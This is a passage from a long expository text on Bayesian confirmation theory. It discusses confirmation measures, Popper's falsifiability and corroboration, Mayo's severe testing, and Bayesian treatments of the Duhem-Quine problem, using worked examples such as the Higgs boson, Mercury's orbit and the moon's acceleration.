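| Theory 2: 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.09 | 11 | **0.90** |
| Theory 3: 0.01 to 0.20 | 0.19 | **24.75** | 0.19 |

Confidence in Theory 1 increased the most. The evidence for Theory 2 removed 90% of the remaining doubt about it. Theory 3 is still improbable, but raising its probability that far from such a low prior took the strongest evidence.

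The likelihood ratio is useful for describing a test because it doesn't depend on the prior. The disease test had a Bayes factor of 18 both times the patient took it. But the first positive result raised the probability of illness by 14 percentage points and the second by 61, so on the other two measures the second result gave much more support.

In *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation and the Problem of Measure Sensitivity* (1999), Branden Fitelson showed that many Bayesian arguments, often made without specifying a measure, hold on some measures and fail on others. Philosophers still disagree about which measure is best. In *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity* (2014), Vassend argues for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, on the grounds that only this measure makes intervals between degrees of support meaningful. Crupi and Tentori prefer relative distance because it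 extends the logical notions of proof and refutation to weaker evidence. According to Strevens, most Bayesians are pluralists who see a use for each measure.

The dispute matters less for a single theory. With a fixed prior, all three measures increase with the posterior, so they rank the evidence in the same order. Surprising predictions and varied evidence therefore give more support on all three. The choice of measure matters when someone claims that one theory has more support than another. It is then safer to give each theory's prior and posterior, since all three measures can be calculated from them.

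### Does this justify hypothetico-deductive inference?

Many Bayesians consider the surprising-prediction result an important success. Scientists seem to treat true predictions as support for a theory. The H-D account describes this practice but does not explain why it is rational, whereas the rules of probability explain why when T implies E. Earman called this a "success story" for the Bayesian approach, and Wesley Salmon thought it identified the grain of truth in the H-D method.

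Bas van Fraassen called the attempted justification "useless" in 1985, for two reasons. One was that theories need auxiliary assumptions to yield predictions. The other attracted almost no attention until Okasha and Thébault (2020) developed it in *Is there a Bayesian justification of hypothetico-deductive inference?* They point out that scientists often learn more from an observation than the theory predicted. For example, a theory may imply only that two quantities are correlated, but scientists who measure them also learn how strongly.

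This matters because conditionalization requires people to use everything they have learned. Suppose someone learns that a fair die landed on six but conditionalizes only on its having landed on an even number. They will calculate that the probability of a six is 1/3, when it should be 1. So when scientists learn a result R that implies E but is more detailed, they need P(T given R), which may be quite different from P(T given E).

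Okasha and Thébault illustrate the problem with five dinner guests who leave their hats on pegs by the door. T is the theory that nobody goes home with their own hat. A scientist outside asks each guest to check their hat, and learns that the first four have someone else's. T implies this result, so the result should support T.

There are 120 ways to distribute five hats among five guests. In 44 of them, nobody gets their own, so if all are equally likely, T starts with a probability of 44/120, or about 0.37. In another 9, the first four guests have the wrong hats and the fifth has the right one. That makes 53 arrangements in which the first four have the wrong hats, and learning that one of these occurred raises the probability of T to 44/53, or about 0.83.

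Now suppose the scientist also learns that guests 1 and 2 have each other's hats, as do guests 3 and 4. The first four still have the wrong hats, as T predicted. But the only hat left is the fifth guest's own, so T is false and its probability falls to 0.

Other details would have raised T's probability. If one of the first four guests has the fifth guest's hat, then the fifth guest must have someone else's, and T is certain. So the figure of 44/53 is an average over the 53 possible arrangements of the hats. T is true in 44 of them and false in the other 9, so its probability would become 1 or 0 once the scientist knew exactly who had which hat. In general, if a prediction comes true, the possible details cannot all lower the theory's probability enough to cancel its gain, but the details that scientists actually find may do so.

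Okasha and Thébault find the same structure in Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's 1887 experiment. Physicists then thought that light traveled through a medium called the ether. Their theory implied that light has the same speed in every direction relative to the ether. Michelson and Morley looked for signs that the Earth's motion through the ether changed the speed of light relative to their apparatus, and found none. On Harvey Brown's reading, this implied that light has the same speed in every direction relative to both the ether and the moving Earth. The theory predicted the first half of this result, but many physicists, including Einstein, took the whole result as strong evidence against the theory.

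In both examples, though, the extra information conflicts with something else the theory implies or leads people to expect. T implies that the fifth guest has the wrong hat, and physicists who believed in the ether expected the Earth's motion to make a difference. On the H-D account, such results would also count against these theories, as long as we consider the whole result. So the examples show that we should judge a theory by the whole result, but they don't show that Bayesians and H-D theorists would reach different verdicts.

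Ignaz Semmelweis's work on childbed fever in the 1840s is a subtler case. In a Vienna hospital, the disease was more common in a ward staffed by doctors, who also performed autopsies, than in one staffed by midwives, who did not. Semmelweis concluded that the doctors were carrying matter from corpses on their hands. He had them wash in chlorinated lime and predicted that the rate would fall. It did, but occasional outbreaks continued. The fall supported his hypothesis, but the remaining cases gave some reason to doubt that matter from corpses was the only cause.

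### When the extra information is harmless

Scientists always learn some details that their theories didn't predict, and many of these plainly don't matter. Okasha and Thébault identify three conditions under which scientists can ignore such details and get exactly the same posterior probability.

Extra information is sometimes irrelevant. Suppose a theory (T) implies that a needle will point to 4 (E). It does, and a fire alarm goes off at the same moment (X). If X is probabilistically independent of both T and E, it doesn't affect the probability of T given E. Since T implies E, the probability that T, E and X are all true is the probability of T and X, which is P(T) × P(X). The probability of E and X is P(E) × P(X). Dividing the first by the second gives the probability of T given E and X. P(X) cancels out, leaving P(T)/P(E), as before.

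Extra precision in a result can also make no difference to the posterior. Suppose a theory implies that a quantity lies between 0 and 10, and an experiment finds that it lies between 3 and 4. Suppose also that, once we know the quantity lies between 0 and 10, every value in that range is equally likely, whether or not we assume the theory. The narrower result then has a probability of one tenth in both cases, so the posterior is the same as if we had learned only that the quantity lies between 0 and 10.

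The remaining condition concerns theories that imply that something will happen in one of several ways. If the ways are equally likely given that the prediction is true, and also equally likely given the theory, learning which one occurred makes no further difference to the theory's probability.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The general test is whether the details are as probable given the theory as given only that its prediction came true.

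### The Higgs boson

Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in the 1960s to help explain how elementary particles get their masses. It was the last particle to be found of those in the standard model, the main theory of elementary particles and their interactions. Physicists found it in 2012 at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Okasha and Thébault, drawing on the philosopher Richard Dawid, describe the prediction as a Higgs boson with a mass between 115 and 141 GeV, the unit physicists use for particle masses. These limits depended partly on earlier experiments. The experimenters found a mass between 125 and 127 GeV, a narrower range than predicted.

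Physicists took the discovery as a triumph for the theory, but the simple theorem doesn't guarantee that the discovery raised the theory's probability. Okasha and Thébault doubt that the condition about precision held. Different masses would have fitted different ideas about physics beyond the standard model, so physicists probably didn't consider every value in the range equally likely.

Okasha and Thébault contrast this with the W boson, which physicists found in 1983. Theory put its mass between 79.6 and 84.4 GeV, and experimenters measured it as between 76 and 86 GeV. The predicted range lies within the measured range, so the theory implied the result and the theorem applies. Yet physicists treated both discoveries as confirmation in the same way. For the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism, theory and experiment have each been the more precise at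 different times over some forty years. Okasha and Thébault know of no sign that physicists' judgments about support changed each time. They conclude that Bayesians have oversold their justification of H-D inference.

The argument from physicists' judgments is weaker than the argument about logic. When a result is more precise than the prediction, the theorem no longer guarantees that the result supports the theory, but it may still support it strongly. If the extra precision usually made little difference to that support, physicists would have no reason to treat these results differently from results that are only as precise as the prediction.

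No one seems to have published a direct reply, but Bayes' theorem suggests one. If T implies E, and the full result R implies E too, the Bayes factor for R is the product of two parts:

[1 / P(E given not-T)] × [P(R given T) / P(R given E and not-T)]

The left-hand part comes from the successful prediction and is greater than 1 as long as E could have failed to occur if T were false. The right-hand part comes from the details. It is 1 if they fit T and its rivals equally well, greater than 1 if they fit T better, and less than 1 if they fit T worse.

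Suppose the chance of finding a particle like the Higgs between 115 and 141 GeV was 10% if the theory was false. The successful prediction then multiplies the theory's odds by 10. Suppose also that the theory makes every mass in that range equally likely, which gives a mass between 125 and 127 GeV a chance of about 7.7%. To cancel the factor of 10, the theory's rivals would together have to give that narrow range a chance of about 77%, assuming there was a particle somewhere in the wider one. Rivals that specific would have been unusual, because precise predictions of the Higgs mass were practically nonexistent, according to King (2021) in *Conjectures and Disconfirmations*. So a Bayesian can explain why the discovery supported the theory even if its rivals did not make all the masses equally likely.

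This explanation needs more than the H-D account provides. Besides knowing that T implies E, one has to estimate how probable the details are under T and under its rivals. Okasha and Thébault accept that a Bayesian could give a fuller analysis of this kind, but they object to the claim that the simple theorem justifies what scientists do, and they seem to be right about that.

King also questions whether the standard model predicted the mass range. The model doesn't fix the mass of the Higgs, and physicists knew it wasn't below about 114 GeV only because earlier searches hadn't found it there. On theoretical grounds alone, he argues, the model allows anything from about 70 to 800 GeV. Minimal supersymmetry, a rival that adds many particles, allows only about 70 to 130 GeV for its lightest Higgs boson. If each model makes every mass in its range equally likely, the chance of finding the particle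 in any 1-GeV interval within both ranges is 1/730 for the standard model and 1/60 for minimal supersymmetry. The measured mass therefore favored minimal supersymmetry by a factor of about 12.

Yet physicists celebrated the discovery as a victory for the standard model. King suggests that they may have been judging how well supported each model was overall, not how much this measurement added. Experimenters had found none of the extra particles that supersymmetry predicts, and the standard model was simpler. The discovery also made many other models less probable, including those with no Higgs boson, which left more probability for the models that survived. The standard model and minimal supersymmetry could both become more probable this way, even though they differ on which other particles exist.

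## Falsifiability and risky predictions

The measured Higgs mass favored minimal supersymmetry over the standard model because minimal supersymmetry allowed a narrower range of masses. Karl Popper thought the most important thing about a theory was how much it rules out. Much of what he wrote about testing follows from Bayes' theorem, but he rejected the Bayesian conclusion that passing a test makes a theory more probable.

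### Theories that forbid something

In *Science*, a lecture about his own work, Popper (1957) traced his view to Vienna in 1919, when he had friends who admired Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler. Popper once told Adler about a child who didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his thousandfold experience, and Popper replied that with this case it was presumably thousand-and-one-fold.

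Popper suspected that Adler had interpreted each earlier case using his theory and then counted it as further support. Adler's theory could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life trying to save a child. On this theory, both men felt inferior, and the first needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, while the second needed to prove that he dared to attempt the rescue. Freud's theory could explain both men just as easily. Einstein's theory, by contrast, would have faced strong evidence against it if starlight had not shifted during the 1919 eclipse.

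Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would refute it, and that the more a theory rules out, the better it is. He held that evidence supports a theory only if it comes from a risky prediction, one we would have expected to fail if we had never heard of the theory. He meant falsifiability as a test of whether a theory is scientific, not whether it is true. He thought Freud and Adler had seen some important things, and he recalled that few of his circle in 1919 would have said they believed Einstein's theory.

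If a theory survives serious attempts to refute it, Popper called it "corroborated." Popper (1962) gives a formula for the degree of corroboration:

corroboration of T by E = [P(E given T) − P(E)] / [P(E given T) − P(T and E) + P(E)]

The result is −1 if E refutes T, and it cannot exceed 1 − P(T), so improbable theories can have the highest scores. Suppose a theory has a prior probability of 0.001 and implies E. If E's prior probability is 0.5, observing E gives a corroboration of 0.33. If it is 0.05, the corroboration is 0.91, although the theory's probability rises only to 0.02. Popper didn't think any formula could capture corroboration completely, because a result corroborates a theory only if it comes from a sincere attempt to refute the theory.

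### Why Popper did not want probable theories

Popper agreed with David Hume that no number of observations can justify a general law. He thought that calling the law probable did not solve the problem, because inferring even a probable law from observations would require a principle of induction, and that principle might itself be only probable. He therefore thought it was a mistake to ask how probable a hypothesis is, and that we should ask instead which tests it has withstood.

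Popper also argues that more informative theories are less probable. "It will rain on Friday and be fine on Saturday" is more informative than "it will rain on Friday," and less probable, because it can be false in more ways. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), he infers that science cannot aim at both growing knowledge and high probability. Newton's theory replaced those of Kepler and Galileo by covering more, and so was less probable in this sense. Anyone who wanted only high probability could stick to statements with almost no information in them.

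The argument shows that probability can't be the only thing scientists want, but it doesn't show that they should be indifferent to it. A bold theory with a low prior can end up with a high posterior, as the comet theory did when its probability rose from 0.1 to 0.99, and a scientist may reasonably want theories that are both informative and probable given the evidence. Improbability is also different from testability, although Popper often treated them as the same. Adding "and undetectable spirits exist" to the wave theory of light makes it less probable but no easier to test.

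### Relying on theories that have passed

*Rational Prediction* (Salmon, 1981) opens with a physicist on a plane who asks a boy which way his helium balloon will move when the plane accelerates. The boy guesses backward. The physicist predicts forward and wins a bet with a flight attendant when the balloon moves forward. The balloon's motion refutes the theory that all loose objects in the cabin move backward. But the physicist also needed a theory to predict the forward motion, and refuting one theory leaves infinitely many others that fit all past observations and make different predictions about what will happen next.

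Popper advised acting on the best-corroborated theory. Yet he also insisted that corroboration is only a report on a theory's past performance and can't be used to predict its future performance. Salmon asks why, in that case, corroboration should guide action.

Popper's ally John Watkins answered that someone who has to choose between two hypotheses can only rely on corroboration. Salmon points out that they could toss a coin, or choose the hypothesis with fewer letters. These are silly methods, but calling them irrational while accepting corroboration assumes what Watkins had to show. Popper answered that no method is more rational than critical discussion. Salmon replies that if no method of prediction has any justification, one could defend predicting with fortune cookies in the same words. Popper also argued that a practical proposal should survive criticism, and that good critics will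 use the best-tested theories. But the critics would still need a reason to trust those theories about the future.

The objection seems decisive. If past tests give us some reason to expect a theory to succeed again, Popper is relying on induction after all, and if they don't, they give us no guidance on which theory to act on. In *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, Norton applies the point to climate science. Governments would have little reason to act on a forecast of further warming if scientists could say only that nobody had refuted it yet. Even Frederick, who defends Popper's general approach, concludes in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction* (2020) that Popper's advice about action is inconsistent with his rejection of induction.

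Norton adds that Popper needs induction even to describe a test. A prediction is risky if we should have expected it to fail, which requires a reasonable expectation about what would happen without the theory.

### The Bayesian version of Popper's rule

Bayesians can explain why risk matters without giving up probable theories. In the forensic psychiatrist's case, the child's two possible answers could not both make guilt more probable, and the same holds for tests with more outcomes. Suppose a test has several possible outcomes, E1, E2 and so on, and exactly one of them will occur. If T is true, it is true together with one of these outcomes, so

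P(T) = P(T and E1) + P(T and E2) + ...

The probability that T and E1 are both true is P(E1) × P(T given E1), and the same goes for the other outcomes. Therefore

P(T) = P(E1) × P(T given E1) + P(E2) × P(T given E2) + ...

The right-hand side is the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by the probability of each outcome. An average can't equal the prior if some of the posteriors are above it and none are below. So an outcome can raise a theory's probability only if some other possible outcome would lower it. If nothing the child did could have lowered the probability of Adler's theory, the child's behavior gave it no support, and neither did the thousand earlier cases if they were like this one.

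This rule is more lenient than Popper's, because an outcome only has to count against the theory, not refute it. The rule therefore allows support for theories that predict only probabilities, like the theory about electron spin.

The averaging result also limits what a theory can gain from an easy test. Suppose T has a prior of 0.8 and implies E, and E has a 75% chance of occurring even if T is false. The chance of observing E is then 95%. If E occurs, the probability of T rises only to 0.84, and if E does not occur, it falls to 0. Weighted by their probabilities, the small gain and the large loss cancel exactly. So nobody can reasonably expect a test to make them more confident in a theory on average.

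### The price of flexibility

Suppose an experiment has 20 possible outcomes. A sharp theory gives one of them a probability of 0.95 and divides the remaining 0.05 equally among the other 19. A flexible theory gives every outcome a probability of 0.05.

| Outcome | Probability under the sharp theory | Probability under the flexible theory | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one the sharp theory predicts | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 to 1 for the sharp theory |
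| Any one of the others | 0.0026 | 0.05 | 19 to 1 for the flexible theory |

If the two theories start out equally probable and are the only candidates, the sharp theory's probability rises to 0.95 if its prediction succeeds and falls to 0.05 if it fails. Each result has a 50% chance, so the average is 0.5, the same as the prior. Success can raise the sharp theory's probability this much because failure would have lowered it by the same amount.

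The flexible theory can also gain support, even though it didn't predict any particular outcome. This happens when the sharp theory's prediction fails, because the flexible theory gave the actual outcome a higher probability. Someone who follows Popper might say that the flexible theory has passed no serious test. A Bayesian would agree that its predictions carried little risk but still prefer it to a rival that predicted the wrong outcome.

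Flexible theories often look better than this after the fact. If a flexible theory has a dial with 20 equally probable settings, each implying a different outcome, someone can turn the dial to fit whatever happens. Suppose outcome 7 occurs, and a sharp theory had given it a probability of 0.95. The flexible theory with its dial at 7 gives that outcome a probability of 1, which is higher. But nobody knew beforehand that the dial should be at 7. Averaged over all 20 settings, the flexible theory gave outcome 7 a probability of only 0.05, so the evidence still favors the sharp theory by 19 to 1.

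The size of the penalty depends on how probable each setting was beforehand. If earlier work had given setting 7 a probability of 0.5, the sharp theory's advantage would be less than 2 to 1. To judge how flexible a theory is, we therefore need to know which settings we had reason to expect before fitting it to the data, as well as how many adjustable parts it has.

### Falsification as elimination

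Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, uses this kind of reasoning to reinterpret Popper. On Costa's account, scientists eliminate a theory when its posterior probability becomes negligible compared with a rival's. Costa calculates the likelihoods by averaging over a theory's adjustable settings, as with the dial. Costa calls a test severe when its results have very different probabilities under the competing theories.

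Costa's main example of elimination is Mercury's orbit. The point where the orbit comes closest to the sun moves about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory implied from the known planets (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). General relativity implies this figure without adjustment. Defenders of Newton suggested that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury.

Depending on its mass and position, Vulcan could have produced many different shifts. Costa represents these by a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 20 arcseconds. On these assumptions, the observed shift favors general relativity by a Bayes factor of about 400. But astronomers had looked for Vulcan and not found it, which makes a large shift much less probable. Once Costa includes the failed searches, the Bayes factor rises to more than 10^17.

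That enormous number depends on the exact shape of the bell curve. The observed shift is almost nine standard deviations from the center, where the curve is extremely thin and nobody has data to check it. Suppose there was a 1% chance that the searches could not have found the matter responsible, perhaps because it was spread out as dust. The Bayes factor would then be about 40,000, which still strongly favors general relativity, but far less than the original number did. The calculation also leaves out other ways of saving Newton's theory, such as a slight change to the law of gravity.

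Costa is right that comparing rivals explains much of what Popper admired, and why he disliked theories that fit everything. But the claim that a theory is never eliminated on its own is too strong. If a theory really implies that E will not occur, and E occurs, Bayes' theorem gives the theory a probability of zero whatever its rivals are. Calling the result a completion of Popper's philosophy is also misleading, since it ranks theories by how probable they are, which Popper thought was the wrong question.

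### Mayo's severity requirement

Like Popper, the philosopher Deborah Mayo emphasizes severe tests, but she accepts induction and rejects the Bayesian account of it. In her view, data are good evidence for a claim only if they fit it and come from a test that would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false.

For example, suppose a scale's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 gram, and it shows 105 grams for a parcel. If the parcel weighed 103 grams or less, the scale would show less than 105 grams at least 97.7% of the time. The claim that the parcel weighs more than 103 grams has therefore passed a severe test. The claim that it weighs more than 104.5 grams has not, because a parcel of exactly 104.5 grams would give a reading of 105 or more about 31% of the time.

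A Bayesian would calculate P(E given not-T) for the first claim by assigning a prior probability to each weight up to 103 grams and averaging over them. Mayo needs no priors, because she considers the case where the claim's falsity would be hardest to detect, a parcel of exactly 103 grams. She also considers every reading that would have fitted the claim at least as well as the one that occurred.

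The two approaches differ more when researchers choose a claim after seeing their results. Suppose a team tests a useless drug in 20 separate subgroups, each with a 5% chance of showing an apparent benefit. The drug appears to work in left-handed men, so the team announces that it helps them. P(E given not-T) seems low, because a useless drug had only a 5% chance of producing that result in left-handed men. But the chance of an apparent benefit in at least one of the 20 subgroups was about 64%. The test was not severe, because the team's method would probably have led to some such announcement anyway.

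A Bayesian can also be skeptical of the announcement, because the other 19 results are part of the evidence and a drug was unlikely to help only left-handed men in the first place. But Mayo (2013), in *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox (iv)*, thinks Bayesians often choose their probabilities to reach a sensible verdict and still miss the reason for it. Here, she would say the fault is in how the team searched.

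Mayo treats irrelevant additions the same way. Suppose starlight bends by the amount general relativity implies, and someone combines general relativity with the claim that the radioactivity of water from the Fukushima nuclear plant is within safe limits. Bayesians usually accept that the starlight gives the combined claim some support. Mayo says it gives none, because nobody tested the water and the procedure would have endorsed the combined claim even if the water were dangerous.

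She has other reasons for refusing to assign probabilities to theories. To calculate P(E given not-T), a Bayesian needs to know how probable the evidence would be if some theory nobody has thought of were true. It is also unclear whether a Bayes factor of 2.5 means the same in one subject as in another. And she thinks the Bayesian definition makes support too easy to get, since a result can raise a claim's probability even if nobody has looked for ways the claim might be false.

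Unknown theories pose the same difficulty for severity. For the parcel, the only alternatives are other weights, and we know how the scale behaves for each. But nobody can say how often an eclipse expedition would find Einstein's value if general relativity were false, because that depends on which other theory is true. Mayo proposes testing smaller claims, such as that starlight bends by 1.75 arcseconds at the edge of the sun. Astronomers can estimate how often their instruments would indicate that amount if the true amount were different.

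This is sensible advice for experimenters, but it leaves parts of the larger theory without support. Any theory that implies the same bending passes the same test, and the test doesn't severely test the parts of general relativity that concern something else. Mayo can accept this, because she doesn't think a theory earns support for its untested parts. But someone deciding how far to trust a theory with only a few tests still needs an estimate for those parts, and severity doesn't provide one.

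### When better measurements make a test easier

Paul Meehl, who admired Popper, argued in 1967 that psychologists were testing theories in a way that became less risky as their methods improved. Physicists, by contrast, often predict a particular value. Suppose a false theory implies that a quantity is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the true value is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. If the theory passes when the measurement is within 10 units of 50, it has about a 20% chance of passing. If more precise instruments allow physicists to require agreement within 1 unit, that chance falls to about 2%.

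Psychologists often predict only the direction of a difference, for example that extraverts will score higher than introverts on some test. Researchers usually count the prediction as successful if the difference is statistically significant, meaning larger than chance alone would usually produce. But almost any two groups of people differ slightly, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the theory. In a small study, such a difference will usually be too small to reach significance, so a false theory will usually fail. In a very large study, even a tiny difference reaches significance, and because it has about an even chance of being in the predicted direction, a false theory passes about half the time.

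In Bayesian terms, success in the very large study can at most double the theory's odds, because P(E given T) can't exceed 1 and P(E given not-T) is about 0.5. Success in the precise physics experiment can multiply the odds by up to 50.

Meehl and David Lykken showed how common such differences are by comparing 15 items, on topics such as family, religion, hobbies and college plans, from a survey of 57,000 high school seniors in Minnesota. All 105 pairs of items had a statistically significant relationship. A psychologist who guessed the direction of any one of these relationships by tossing a coin would have had about a 50% chance of a significant result supporting the guess.

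## Auxiliary assumptions: what a test result says about the theory itself

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1904–5 that physicists usually derive predictions from a theory T together with auxiliary assumptions A, so a failed prediction shows only that T and A are not both true. An experiment reveals an error among the premises, but Duhem wrote that "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us" (quoted in Mayo 1996, *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*). Refutation in physics is therefore seldom as simple as in Popper's examples, where a single observation that a theory forbids shows the theory to be false.

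Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, describes one of Duhem's examples. If light consists of particles, as Newton thought, it should travel faster in water than in air, and if it consists of waves, slower. Léon Foucault found that it travels slower. Some physicists thought this settled the matter, but defenders of the particle theory could have changed their auxiliary assumptions again, as they had done to derive diffraction. Jean-Baptiste Biot, one of the theory's most persistent defenders, gave it up after the experiment. Duhem thought Biot was right to do so, though logic didn't require it, and that "good sense" had guided him. Gillies accepts this but considers it the start of an analysis, since Duhem, whose own good sense led him to reject atoms and relativity, doesn't explain what good sense consists of.

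In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that we can hold on to any statement if we change enough of our other beliefs, and that we can test science against experience only as a whole, including mathematics and logic. This went further than Duhem, who had made his claim only about physics and about limited groups of hypotheses. Gillies agrees with Duhem that the group is limited, because astronomers who calculated the orbit of Uranus relied on many assumptions, but not on the assumption that bees make honey from nectar. The question of which premise to blame is now usually called the Duhem-Quine problem.

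### When a successful prediction lowers a theory's probability

Successful predictions raise the same question. On the H-D account, E confirms T relative to A, which doesn't help someone who doubts A. Strevens points out that when T and A together imply E, observing E can make the conjunction of T and A more probable while making T itself less probable.

Suppose a detective thinks there is a 50% chance that the butler committed a burglary, and a 20% chance that he had a key. If the butler did it with a key, there will be no sign of a break-in, and if he did it without one, there will be. If someone else did it, the chance of no break-in is 50%. The detective finds no sign of a break-in. The probability that the butler did it with a key rises from 10% to about 29%. But the probability that he did it at all falls from 50% to the same 29%, because he would probably have had to break in.

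If the detective had been certain that the butler had a key, the same evidence would have raised the probability of the butler's guilt from 50% to 67%. The more confident we are in the auxiliary assumptions, the more we can usually learn about the theory from a result.

### Dividing the blame for a failure

Suppose a theory T has a probability of 0.9, an auxiliary assumption A has a probability of 0.6, and the two are independent. The probability that both are true is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. If a prediction then fails, and all we learn is that T and A are not both true, the remaining probability is 0.46, made up of 0.36 for T without A, 0.06 for A without T, and 0.04 for neither. We divide each of these by 0.46 so that they add up to 1 again. The probability of T has then fallen from 0.9 to about 0.78, and that of A has fallen much further, from 0.6 to about 0.13.

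Real observations usually show more than that a prediction failed. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, returns to a case he first analyzed in 1979. Over the centuries, the moon appears to speed up very slightly. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory implied this, and astronomers celebrated. In the nineteenth century, John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's calculation, and the corrected prediction no longer matched the observations. Astronomers treated the mismatch as a minor embarrassment.

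Dorling asks whether this was dogmatic. T is the relevant part of Newton's theory. A is the assumption that neither tidal friction nor anything else was changing the Earth's rotation enough to matter. Astronomers used the Earth's rotation as their clock, so if that rotation was slowing, the moon would seem to speed up.

Dorling again sets the priors at 0.9 for T and 0.6 for A, his guess at what a typical astronomer believed. If A is false, he gives the observed speeding-up a probability of 1/20 whether or not T is true, because an unknown influence could have produced many different values. If A is true and T is false, some other theory of gravity must explain the result. Most rivals to Newton's theory implied no speeding-up, or far too much, so Dorling assigns only 1/50 of the rivals' total probability to theories that would produce the right kind of effect. He multiplies this by the same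 1/20 for getting the amount right, which gives 1/1,000.

| | Before | After learning only that T and A are not both true | After the observation, on Dorling's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| T and A both true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.897 |
| T false, A true | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.003 |
| Both false | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.100 |

The probability of Newton's theory falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while that of A falls from 0.6 to 0.003. If Laplace's calculation had been right, so that T and A implied the observation, the probability of T would have risen to about 0.996 on the same figures. So astronomers could reasonably have treated the result as strong support for Newton's theory before Adams corrected the calculation, and as a small problem for it afterward.

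The priors matter less here than one might expect. If T starts at 0.6 and A at 0.9, T falls only to 0.56, while A falls to 0.07. The hypothesis with the lower prior therefore doesn't always lose more probability. Newton's theory lost little because hardly any rival could explain the moon's motion without also giving up A. Dorling thinks this is seldom true of theories in the social sciences. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. They rose, and since rival theories could easily explain the rise, Marx's theory became much less probable.

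A failed prediction can even support a theory. Physicists once tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents, and found the expected effect, but its size was off by a factor of two. Dorling argues that this result would have been very surprising under any other explanation of magnetism, so physicists counted it in the theory's favor. Relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the discrepancy.

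### Strevens's general rule

Bayes' theorem gives T and A definite posteriors after any failed prediction, provided that someone supplies all the probabilities. Strevens considers this a redescription of the problem, because it doesn't tell us in general which hypothesis will suffer. In 2001 he proposed a rule for cases in which the evidence affects T and A only by showing that they are not both true:

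P(T given E) = P(T) × [1 − P(A given T)] / [1 − P(A given T) × P(T)]

With the figures above, this gives 0.78. If we were 99% sure of A, the probability of T would fall from 0.9 to 0.08. In general, T's probability falls more when A is well supported and less when T is, and the same holds for A with the roles reversed.

The formula contains P(A given T) rather than P(A) because T and A are seldom independent. Scientists have often relied on A in earlier tests of T, so if A is false, those tests lose their value and T becomes less probable. Strevens argues that P(A given T) is still usually high when P(A) is high, which is enough for the rule of thumb to hold.

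Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's simplifying assumption is much stronger than it looks, as the four rows of the table help to show. The failed prediction rules out the first row. The other three can keep their old proportions only if they all make the evidence equally probable, and in Dorling's case those probabilities differ by a factor of 50. If A has a prior probability of 0.99, Strevens's formula lowers the probability of T to 0.08, but Dorling's likelihoods lower it only to 0.75.

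Strevens replied that he meant the formula to isolate the part of the evidence's effect that comes from refuting the combination. His later notes apply it to cases where the evidence has little other effect, and he thinks the irregular orbit of Uranus was one. This reply defends the formula but limits its use considerably, because someone who wants to know how probable T is now needs the whole effect and has to estimate the likelihoods to get it.

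### Can a reconstruction justify any verdict?

Mayo compares reconstructions like Dorling's to homework problems in which the student is given the verdict that scientists reached and has to find probabilities that lead to it. Swapping the figures for T and A reverses the verdict. Duhem asked which premise is false, and in her view a description of someone's beliefs doesn't answer that question.

She also thinks Dorling's figure of 0.003 for A is too low. The mismatch gave astronomers a reason not to blame Newton's theory yet, but it gave them little evidence that the tides were responsible. On her account, a failed prediction counts against T only if A has passed a severe test, and scientists may blame A only if the claim that A is false has passed one. Until then, they should leave the question open. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) defends a similar option for followers of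 Popper, who can rate auxiliary assumptions by how well they have withstood tests of their own.

Mayo is right that the calculation can't find the error by itself, but Dorling's figures are less arbitrary than the comparison suggests. His verdict depends mainly on the claim that few rivals to Newton's theory would have made the moon speed up by about the right amount, and historians can check this for the rivals that astronomers knew about. The verdict would hold even if the share of such rivals were 1/5 instead of 1/50, a large mistake, because T would still end at 0.87 and A at 0.03. Scientists can use a calculation like this to decide which assumption to investigate first, but they need separate evidence to confirm the diagnosis, in this case about the Earth's rotation. Astronomers now accept that the tides are slowing the Earth's rotation.

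### Neptune and Vulcan

Philosophers call a change to the auxiliary assumptions ad hoc when its purpose is to save a theory from a failed prediction. The term is usually a criticism, and psychologists often treat making such changes as a flaw in human reasoning. But as Gershman (2019) notes, they can also lead to discoveries, and the standard example is the discovery of Neptune.

In the early 1840s Uranus was the outermost known planet, and it was straying from the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. Adams and the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that no planet lay beyond Uranus. Working independently, they calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the irregularities. In September 1846 observers found Neptune less than one degree from the predicted position.

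Le Verrier then tried the same approach with the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit, and proposed a planet called Vulcan. This time the main theory, Newtonian gravity, was at fault. Nobody ever found the planet, and general relativity explained the shift without it.

Strevens calls a rescue "glorious" if the theory was much more probable than the auxiliary assumption being replaced, and "desperate" if it was much less probable. His example of a desperate rescue is from Immanuel Velikovsky, a psychiatrist who thought that giant comets passing close to the Earth had caused the miracles in the Bible. To explain why there were so few reports of these worldwide disasters, Velikovsky proposed that humanity had repressed the memory. Most people thought his comet theory was much less probable than the assumption that survivors would remember the disasters, so they counted the scarcity of reports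 against the theory.

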